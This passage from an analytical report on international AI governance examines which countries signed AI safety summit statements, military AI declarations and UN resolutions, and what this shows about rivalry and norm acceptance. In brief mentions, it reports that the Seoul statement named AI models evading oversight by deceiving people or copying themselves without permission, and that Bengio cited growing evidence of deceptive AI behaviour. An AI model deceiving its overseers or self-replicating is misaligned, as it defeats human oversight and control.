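| Text | Host | Core wording | China | United States | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UK | Frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | Governments will help identify risk thresholds and promote outside evaluation of frontier models | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
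| Paris statement, February 2025 | France, with India | AI should be open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU. The list of Paris signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

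Counts of Seoul's signatories vary because the summit produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from a larger group adopted a statement the next day. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 11 signatories for Seoul, which matches the leaders' declaration. China signed neither text.

### Why China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul

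The Bletchley Declaration contained a strong warning but required little of its signatories, who agreed to build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances. China could sign without changing any policy. Chinese officials had some reason to distrust the text because the host was a close American ally, but they accepted it.

The Seoul statement was more specific. Ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries, where those models could pose severe risks. The two risks they named were that a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds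 at which such risks would become severe.

In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government reported that Chinese officials had attended in person and joined the safety discussions. It did not explain why China was not listed as a signatory.

The content is a more plausible reason for the change than British sponsorship, which cannot explain it alone because Britain was a host both times. Governments that promote outside evaluations must persuade or compel their own developers to open up their models, and China has several frontier developers. India had much less at stake, and it signed. However, the United States also signed, despite having the most frontier developers of any country, so this burden alone doesn't explain who signed.

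Brazil and Ireland also backed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement. Neither is a rival of Britain or South Korea, and Ireland was still represented through the EU. Some countries may be missing from such lists for practical reasons, such as a minister who could not attend or a text that arrived too late for officials to clear.

### A network formed without China

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain set up the first, and the United States, Japan and Singapore soon followed. The institutes' international network grew out of a smaller meeting on the second day of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from ten AI companies to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing. The countries were Australia, Canada,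 France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, and none of the companies was Chinese.

The same ten countries and the EU then agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the network's founding text. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with Kenya as an additional member.

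China did not turn this network down. Its founders had begun meeting as a group at Bletchley, and China was outside the group from the start. China's absence is therefore no evidence that it rejects safety testing. Rivalry is a likely reason for the exclusion, but India and Brazil were outside the group as well. China also had no equivalent institute at the time, though this can't be the whole explanation because Australia had none either. (China announced a counterpart of its own around the time of the Paris summit.)

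The founders may have had a good reason to keep the group small. As with nuclear safety technology, some of the methods and results the institutes share could help a hostile government.

The network may also help to explain why China stayed out of the ministerial statement. The signatories planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". By signing, Chinese ministers would have endorsed cooperation that other countries had designed without them. This could have made them more inclined to object, as Wiener's theory predicts. But 17 of the signatories had also been outside the founding group, so exclusion did not usually lead to refusal.

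Ideology is a weaker explanation for that decision. In the separate leaders' declaration, the ten countries and the EU called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", according to the UK government's copy. Beijing would have found this hard to sign, but the phrase does not appear in the ministerial statement.

### Paris: China signs and the United States does not

According to CSIS, Britain limited the Bletchley summit to 100 participants, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit. The French government also shifted the focus from safety to adoption and investment.

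The resulting statement covers access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. In a short passage on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" and note the voluntary commitments made there. The signatories include China and Brazil, which had not signed the Seoul summit's ministerial statement.

Much of the Paris text suited China. It favours open AI models, which Chinese companies were already releasing, along with capacity-building for developing countries and a larger role for the UN. The Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, told the summit that China wanted to work with others on AI security and build a "community with a shared future for mankind", as PYMNTS reported. Adamson and Madhani reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (2025) that Zhang wanted China to help set global AI rules,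 and that Chinese officials had criticised Western limits on access to the technology. Signing therefore let Beijing contrast itself favourably with Washington while giving up almost nothing.

Neither the United States nor Britain at first explained why it refused to sign the Paris declaration, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. CSIS, relying on press reports, later said the United States objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections concern the declaration's content but have little to do with safety.

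Britain objected for different reasons. A government spokesman said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). PYMNTS reported that a British government source also cited wording that Britain had been unable to change. Britain, one of France's closest partners, was thus objecting partly to procedure.

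Most coverage focused on these two refusals, but four other Bletchley signatories are also missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest public account of the American position. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he told the summit, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and spoke instead about "AI opportunity". He said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

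Vance's most specific complaints were about allies. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its data protection law, the GDPR, which he said imposed endless compliance costs on small firms. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. But he did ask for international rules that foster AI technology and do not strangle it.

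He also suggested that large companies seek safety rules to protect their dominance. When a dominant company asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Chinese critics make much the same argument about the United States, and they could cite Vance's own promises that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that his government would ensure the most powerful systems were built in the United States with American chips.

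China came up only indirectly. With Zhang sitting nearby, Vance warned that buying subsidised technology such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was warning about Chinese products, and did not cite China's support for the Paris statement as a reason to object to it.

### What Paris implies about a source effect

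The United States did not sign this statement, although its sponsors were France, a treaty ally, and India, a partner, and China was only one signatory among many. This suggests that the United States did not judge AI statements mainly by whether a rival had sponsored them.

In February 2026 the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration together with China and 84 other countries, so a Chinese signature was evidently not enough to deter it. Daily Sabah (2026) described the declaration as containing no concrete commitments. The United States had also signed the earlier Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

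Much of Vance's speech was about European regulation, and the Trump administration may have distrusted the statement because it came from a European host. That would be a narrower source effect, arising from a rivalry over who writes the rules for American technology companies. But the administration had said so much against regulation in general that its views on the statement's content are enough to explain the refusal.

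The most obvious difference between the Seoul and Paris summits was the American president. Biden's administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which had much stronger language on safety, while Trump's administration rejected the milder Paris text three weeks after he took office. The United States can therefore refuse a text from a friendly country. But neither China nor any other American rival sponsored any of the three, so we can't tell from them whether the United States would treat the same text worse if China had written it.

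### The military declarations

States have been more cautious about signing declarations on military AI, where restraint could lose them an advantage. The United States sponsored one of the four main texts, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The other three came from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

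| Text | Sponsor or host | Endorsing states | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | 54 by March 2024 | No | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | South Korea | 61 | No | Yes |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Spain | 45 | No | No |

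Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 signatories and notes that Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council missing. *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023) puts the number at more than 60 and calls the text "modest". Critics complained that it did not address AI-guided drones or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The signatories recognised in the call that each state applies military AI differently (REAIM, 2023).

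The United States presented its own framework at the same summit, while China recommended working through the UN, the South China Morning Post reported in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. China accepted the Dutch and Korean text but did not join the American one. Of the seven texts, these two come closest to a test of the source effect, because they were both non-binding, covered the same subject and appeared in the same year.

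DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that China and Russia may have objected more to who wrote the declaration than to its substance. That may be right, but the two texts differed. States that endorsed the Political Declaration accepted ten specific measures. They agreed, for instance, that militaries should use AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

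Endorsing the declaration also meant joining a process led by Washington. In March 2024 the State Department hosted the first meeting of the endorsing states, where they planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). A government that preferred to work through the UN would have had reason to stay away even if it liked all ten measures. Two American partners, Israel and Ukraine, were also not among the first 31 endorsers. DailyAI suggests this was because both were using AI in ongoing wars.

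China's next decision further weakens the case for a source effect. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that China sent a delegation to the 2024 Seoul summit and took part in the ministerial meeting but did not endorse the Blueprint. The Netherlands and South Korea were still leading the series, as they had been when China signed in 2023, so American sponsorship cannot explain the refusal. Chinese officials may still have seen the REAIM process as friendly to Washington.

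Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, one of the Blueprint's most sensitive points, does not seem to have been the obstacle to China's endorsement either. China accepted that principle in its statement with the United States two months later. The 2026 text (REAIM, 2026) does not mention nuclear weapons, and China still did not endorse it. China may have objected to something else in both texts, or it may have wanted the discussion to take place at the UN.

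### Why neither power endorsed the 2026 text

The Pathways document has many recommendations but few firm demands. It asks states to "consider" risk assessments before they deploy military AI, and to exchange information voluntarily and only where consistent with national security. It also recommends thorough testing, training for operators, and AI tools that support human judgement without replacing it. The document mentions artificial superintelligence as something that could outpace methods for checking whether systems are reliable.

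Despite these qualifications, the A Coruña Declaration was the first REAIM text that neither China nor the United States endorsed, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed it by late February. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsers, including Pakistan, India's nuclear-armed rival, but not India or Brazil.

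The United States followed the same pattern here as at the AI summits. Biden's administration endorsed the first two REAIM texts, and Trump's did not endorse the third, although it was hardly more demanding. The United States and China also have large military AI programmes, and so more to lose from restraint than most endorsers, but this was already true when both signed in 2023.

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates as saying that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS points to American threats to annex Greenland, among other disputes. A dispute between allies can thus reduce support for a norm even when neither ally wrote it and the countries holding back do not object to the text.

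### How much a signature says

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first REAIM text and the Paris statement, which committed their signatories to little. It did not join the four texts with more detailed recommendations. This resembles the pattern in UN human rights reviews, where governments readily accept general recommendations but often decline specific ones. But seven texts are a small sample, and three of the four that China did not join came later, when its relations with the summits' organisers may have changed.

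A made-up example shows why signatures on vague texts are poor evidence of what governments intend. Suppose half of all governments intend to require safety testing. If 90% of those governments sign a vague text, but so do 85% of the others, a signature raises the chance that a government intends to require testing from 50% to only 51%. If 70% of those governments sign a specific text, but only 20% of the others do, a signature raises the chance to 78%.

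Refusals to sign can also be a poor measure of support for safety norms. Some advocates of AI safety opposed the Paris statement because it did too little. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. Britain's objection about national security also suggests that it wanted the statement to do more. If researchers counted Paris signatures as support for safety norms, they would rank China above Britain, which had founded the first safety institute and kept it running after the summit under a new name, the AI Security Institute.

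## UN resolutions and votes on AI

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly, about three months apart. Every UN member has a seat in the Assembly, so neither country could shut the other out. The two resolutions are the closest thing to a natural experiment on AI norms, because the sponsor varied without researchers arranging it. Both are non-binding and concern only civilian uses of AI.

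### Each rival backs the other's text

The Assembly adopted the American-led resolution, 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. Its subject is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a phrase taken from Biden's 2023 executive order, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). When the United States circulated the draft on 11 March, it had 54 co-sponsors, including Brazil and South Africa but not China. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had sought China's support since December, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2024). China joined "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

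The UN library's record of the General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists 123 countries as final sponsors, including China and India but not Russia. Axios reports that American diplomats accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Developing countries, for instance, obtained language on the threat to jobs and the need for electricity and broadband.

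China's resolution, number 78/311, passed without a vote on 1 July. More than 140 countries, including the United States, sponsored it, according to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role", as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

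The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela among the first sponsors of China's draft. None of these five opponents of the United States had sponsored the American resolution, yet the Chinese text reaffirms that resolution by number and repeats its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". This could be a source effect, in which the five governments accepted the American phrase because China presented it, but they may simply have preferred the rest of the Chinese text.

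### How the wording differed

| | American-led resolution (78/265) | Chinese-led resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe AI that serves development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Testing | Encourages evaluation and testing before deployment | Mentions testing only as a stage in a system's life cycle |
| Human rights | Countries should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Countries must respect human rights in general |
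| Technology transfer | "on mutually agreed terms" | The same words |
| Business | National rules should support innovation and investment | Countries should provide a "non-discriminatory business environment" |

The American text contains a mild version of the testing norm. In it, the UN General Assembly encouraged members to promote "evaluation, testing, prevention and mitigation" of risks before AI systems are deployed, but only "where appropriate" and "in line with their national priorities and circumstances". The text did not mention risk thresholds or outside evaluators who would check a model before release. In the human rights reviews, governments accepted most requests with this kind of wording.

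Two months after sponsoring this text, China did not join the Seoul ministerial statement, which, unlike the UN text, mentioned thresholds and outside evaluations. The United States did not host the Seoul meeting, so if China had mainly wanted to avoid American sponsorship, it should have found that statement easier to accept. The statement's more demanding content better explains China's absence, although China's chance to influence the UN text from the beginning may also have mattered.

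The Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves out the testing clause. In it, members agreed that all countries should have "equal opportunities" to develop and use AI, and they called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Fu used that last clause against the United States the day the resolution was adopted. According to ABC News, he said that a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips did not foster an inclusive business environment. The Treasury had announced the proposal ten days before the United States co-sponsored the clause, so the two governments evidently read it differently.

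Such vague wording may be intentional. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) finds that China deliberately used ambiguous language about AI at the UN in 2024 and 2025. Broad principles suit many political systems, limit outside scrutiny and leave China free to set its own policy at home. The American clause on testing has similar effects, because a government could satisfy it with almost any test.

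### What the mutual support rules out

Two acceptances are strong evidence against a large source effect but weak evidence against a small one. Suppose each country would accept a text like these from a friendly sponsor 90% of the time. The chance that both accept is then:

- 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% if rivalry makes no difference
- 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 71% if rivalry lowers acceptance by six points, as one step of political distance did in the human rights reviews
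- 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% if rivalry lowers acceptance to 30%

The observed outcome is nine times as likely with no source effect as with the very large one, but only slightly more likely with no effect than with the small one.

The calculation assumes that the two decisions were independent, but they may not have been. China might have supported the American text partly to secure the American support it would soon need for its own. Such an exchange would show that rivals can trade endorsements, but not that either didn't care who the sponsor was. Sponsoring the American text also committed a country to little. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* notes that the text sets goals and principles but creates no rules and doesn't start treaty negotiations.

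Going through the UN probably helped the civilian AI resolution win China's support. China prefers to work there, and the resolution followed months of open consultation. China declined to join the declaration on military AI, which the United States had drafted on its own. But military restraint is a harder subject, so this comparison can't show how much the forum mattered.

### A panel that neither rival proposed

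The Assembly then created two bodies that cannot make binding rules, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others.

Both ideas came from a UN advisory body in September 2024, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Governments committed to them the same month in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiations over the details. The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus in August 2025.

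The United States, by then under Trump, did not ask for a vote on it. But in the same meeting, the US did demand a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia, and cast the only vote against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that vote as 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions.

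A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", CSIS reports. The United States was absent from the launch of the Dialogue the next day.

China took the opposite position in the same debate. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, wanted norms and standards to come from international consensus, and warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS takes as a reference to American export controls. CSIS argues that China sees the UN as a place to blunt American leadership. That is plausible, but China could also sincerely prefer shared rules.

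### The vote of February 2026

In February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. All four had sponsored the American resolution of 2024.

The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted", first appealing to sovereignty. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

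Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. It repeated the group's demand for frameworks that guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries". In August the group's speaker, from Iraq, had cited sovereignty to claim a part for developing countries in making international rules for AI. The United States, by contrast, cited it to keep the UN out of the matter.

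The panel's main purpose is to assess evidence, including evidence of danger. China, speaking for itself, urged it to make capacity-building a "core issue". This was a request to change the panel's priorities rather than an objection to the panel.

The text that created the panel came from Spain, a NATO ally of the United States, and Costa Rica, a friendly country. Many other American partners, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. So the US vote was not simply a rejection of a rival's proposal.

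Rivalry could still have influenced the American response indirectly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that international efforts on AI favoured "burdensome regulations" and were subject to growing Chinese influence, and it listed countering that influence as a goal. Washington may distrust a norm because China supports it or could gain control of the institution behind it, even when someone else proposed it. That would be a source effect in a looser sense. But the plan was already public when the United States let the panel through by consensus in August, so suspicion of China cannot by itself explain why the American response changed.

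The New Delhi summit is a useful comparison because it took place in the same month as the vote. China supported both the summit's declaration, which Washington accepted, and the UN panel, which Washington refused, so Chinese support does not distinguish the two. Unlike the declaration, the UN text gave the UN a role and created a standing institution, and both differences fit the reasons the American delegate gave.

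Exclusion from the drafting explains even less, because the United States, like every UN member, could take part in the negotiations on resolution 79/325 and still objected to the outcome. Wiener's theory predicts that access reduces objections, so this case is evidence against it. The evidence is weak, though, because a government that wants no UN role in AI has little reason to use its access to improve the text.

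### Ukraine's objection to a Russian nominee

Ukraine's abstention does concern an adversary. Its delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest.

This is a limited source effect. Ukraine, which was at war with Russia, would probably not have abstained over a conflict of interest if Poland had nominated the banker. But Ukraine also had a reason for concern beyond the nominee's nationality. Experts who assess AI risks can influence which dangers governments take seriously, and an expert who answers to a hostile state could misuse that position.

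Ukraine distrusted the Russian nominee but welcomed the panel itself, joining the EU's statement of welcome on the day it abstained. It could not vote against one person because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, a procedure that Mexico's delegate also regretted. Separate votes would have let Ukraine oppose the Russian nominee and support the other 39. The vote count would then have shown an objection to a rival's candidate instead of a general reservation about the list.

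### The panel's report and the Geneva meeting

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and the economy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). One of its findings is that governments need evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. In his view, scientists cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm.

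A UN panel might give a safety norm a sponsor that is neither American nor Chinese, but only if governments consider the panel independent. Britain's delegate made this point in February, when he asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. CSIS found that many Western governments wanted an expert-driven process, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape the panel. For the Trump administration, however, UN backing is itself a reason to distrust a finding. The panel's support could therefore make a testing norm more acceptable to the Kenyan government but less acceptable to the American one.

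The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on an international law blog. The Dialogue's official website, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one theme and closing gaps in access as another. Access was the recurring topic in Geneva, and delegations said very little about where governments should deal with AI as a danger to peace or security.

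Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair of the Dialogue, gave a likely reason shortly before the meeting. He told UN News that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that developing countries fear falling too far behind to catch up (interview republished in Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

### What consensus and votes conceal

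A consensus in the General Assembly means only that nobody asked for a vote. After the Assembly adopted the American resolution in 2024, Thomas-Greenfield said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", but 70 of them had not sponsored the text. Some may have disliked it but seen no point in losing a vote. The United States joined the consensus on the panel in August 2025, but turned out to oppose the panel.

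Delegations can also accept words in a shared text that they would not choose themselves. Both 2024 resolutions contain strong language on human rights, and China sponsored both. In Geneva, however, the Group of 77 and China issued a joint statement that did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, as EJIL: Talk! observes. The statements of Japan and Türkiye did not mention them either, while those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and Japan is an American ally, so the division did not simply follow alliances. A short statement can omit a subject for many reasons, but someone who had read only the resolutions would have expected nearly every speech to mention human rights.

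A recorded vote shows who objects, but it also leaves some members' views and reasons unclear. Only 121 of the 193 members took a position on the panel's membership, and the other 72 were not necessarily silent supporters of the United States. In a vote on the Commonwealth of Independent States the previous August, 59 members also took no position. Some delegations are small and miss meetings, and a country that falls two years behind on its UN contributions can lose its vote. Paraguay and Tunisia took positions, but the UN's summary of the meeting gives no reasons for them. Paraguay could have cast the same vote because it shared the American view of sovereignty or because it wanted to please Washington.

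## How Global South governments have responded

Critics of AI safety diplomacy often say that developing countries reject it as a Western agenda. The claim is plausible because wealthy countries wrote most of the early summit texts, developers test their models mainly in English, and the gravest risks on the agenda come from systems that very few developing countries can build. A health minister who wants AI for rural clinics could easily see safety rules as one more obstacle from countries that already have the technology.

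However, much of the evidence for this claim comes from scholars and campaigners, and governments often say something different.

### What governments say and what others say for them

Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that American and European institutions dominate the rules for AI, and that poorer countries' dependence on foreign systems amounts to a "contemporary form of technological colonialism". They object mainly to exclusion and to rules written for European conditions, and do not argue that AI needs no safeguards.

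Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* argues that safety discussions often focus on frontier risks and ignore harms already common in Africa, such as targeted hate and damage to elections. The think tank wants developers to be accountable for these harms from design through use, which would broaden the safety agenda. The AI Now Institute, a campaigning research group in New York, also says that summit agreements cover a narrow range of future risks. But it warns against treating the Global South as a single political actor, since India, Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates compete for investment and leadership.

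Several Global South governments accepted the safety agenda early. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. At the Paris summit in 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks, The Wire reported.

At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Abhishek Singh, who helps lead the Indian government's AI programme, said that nobody disagrees with safe and trusted AI. He accepted that frontier models pose risks, but said that listing the risks was not enough without tools to measure and reduce them (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

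Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, was more critical, but he objected much more to how safety norms were set than to their content. He said that the Global South had always been excluded from the safety conversation, and that Kenya was the only Global South member of the international network of safety institutes. He also called benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, a form of power, because whoever writes them decides which harms count. He still wanted developing countries to do more safety work, with computing power for their researchers, test data in their own languages and a safety report of their own.

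Both men were speaking at the launch of a safety network, where outright hostility to safety would have been odd, so their governments' behaviour is better evidence than their remarks.

### From safety to impact in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country. Its organisers chose the themes of people, planet and progress, and gave most attention to spreading the benefits of AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts the references to AI safety in the declarations of the four summits, and finds 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi.

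The final declaration does not contain the word "safety". In the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the signatories call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and support voluntary measures led by industry. They do not mention dangerous capabilities or tests before release. Early reports counted 86 signatory countries, but the ministry now lists 90, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes the United States, China, Russia and every member of the G7, but not South Africa, Nigeria or Pakistan.

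The change of frame does not prove that the Global South rejects safety. The references had already fallen by more than half in Paris, where France was the main host, though these counts are rough because the texts differ in length. Many of the countries that had written the earlier safety texts also signed this one.

The United States may have influenced the wording. It had refused to sign in Paris, and Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that India delayed the declaration by a day to gain as many signatures as possible. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the American signature as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". But the word was already missing before the delay. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that circulated among EU governments nine days before the summit, lacks it and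 has the same passage on security as the final declaration.

India also had its own reasons to emphasise growth over risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains for chips and AI, during the summit. India also signed a statement with Washington that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, places India closer to the American position than the European one because India emphasises opportunity and does not promote binding rules. None of this shows whether India left out "safety" to please Washington, to attract companies or because Indian officials preferred other words.

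### The safety work that continued

Before the summit, a working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. The declaration calls it the Trusted AI Commons. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, treats the new name as a sign of unresolved disagreement over AI governance, but does not say who wanted the change.

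The contents of the Commons still look like safety work. According to CPPR, it will hold evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing methods, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Countries can adapt the material to their own rules, and India will host a small secretariat.

By February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons, a practical safety project. Nigeria was among them, though it is not listed as a signatory of the main declaration, which is a general text. The United States signed the declaration but did not endorse the Commons.

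The research network's organisers made a similar name change. The title of the launch event refers to a "Global South AI Safety Research Network", but the founders launched it as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are research and civil society organisations from India, Africa and Brazil, among other places, with support from the Indian government. They plan to build benchmarks in more languages, classify harms to women, advise governments on buying AI, improve evaluation methods and test health information systems.

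Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what English-language tests can miss. If a pregnant woman in Malawi tells a health chatbot in the local language that her waters have broken, her words literally mean that she has thrown away water. A model that relies on the literal meaning might not send her to a clinic.

The New Delhi summit did not, however, strengthen the promises AI companies had made in Seoul, which still stand. In Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The 13 companies that signed the New Delhi commitments promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use their models, and to strengthen tests across languages and cultures. Those tests could catch the Malawian mistake, but would not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

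India has kept a national AI Safety Institute. Government guidelines described by PIB, the government's press office, use that name, so Indian officials evidently do not object to the word "safety".

### The African Union, Brazil and BRICS

The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that shares some wording with the EU's AI Act. Its authors kept the goal of ethical, safe and secure AI, but they replaced the EU's ranking of systems by level of risk with four kinds of risk:

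- Environmental risks include electronic waste and the water that data centres use.
- System-level risks include bias, discrimination and failures of data protection.
- Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI.
- Risks to African values include disinformation and the loss of local knowledge.

Okolo and Raji connect the first category to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, often by foreign companies. None of the four categories specifically addresses catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. This omission could reflect African priorities, but a regional body also has less reason to write rules for frontier developers when its members have none.

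Brazil has gone further towards binding rules. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, bans some uses and requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. Before releasing a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, a developer would have to document its tests and any risks it could not remove. This is close to the testing norm in Western safety texts, but the bill defines systemic risk by a model's effects on people's rights, not by its dangerous capabilities. The bill also requires developers to pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which matters to Brazilian artists and publishers but has little to do with frontier safety.

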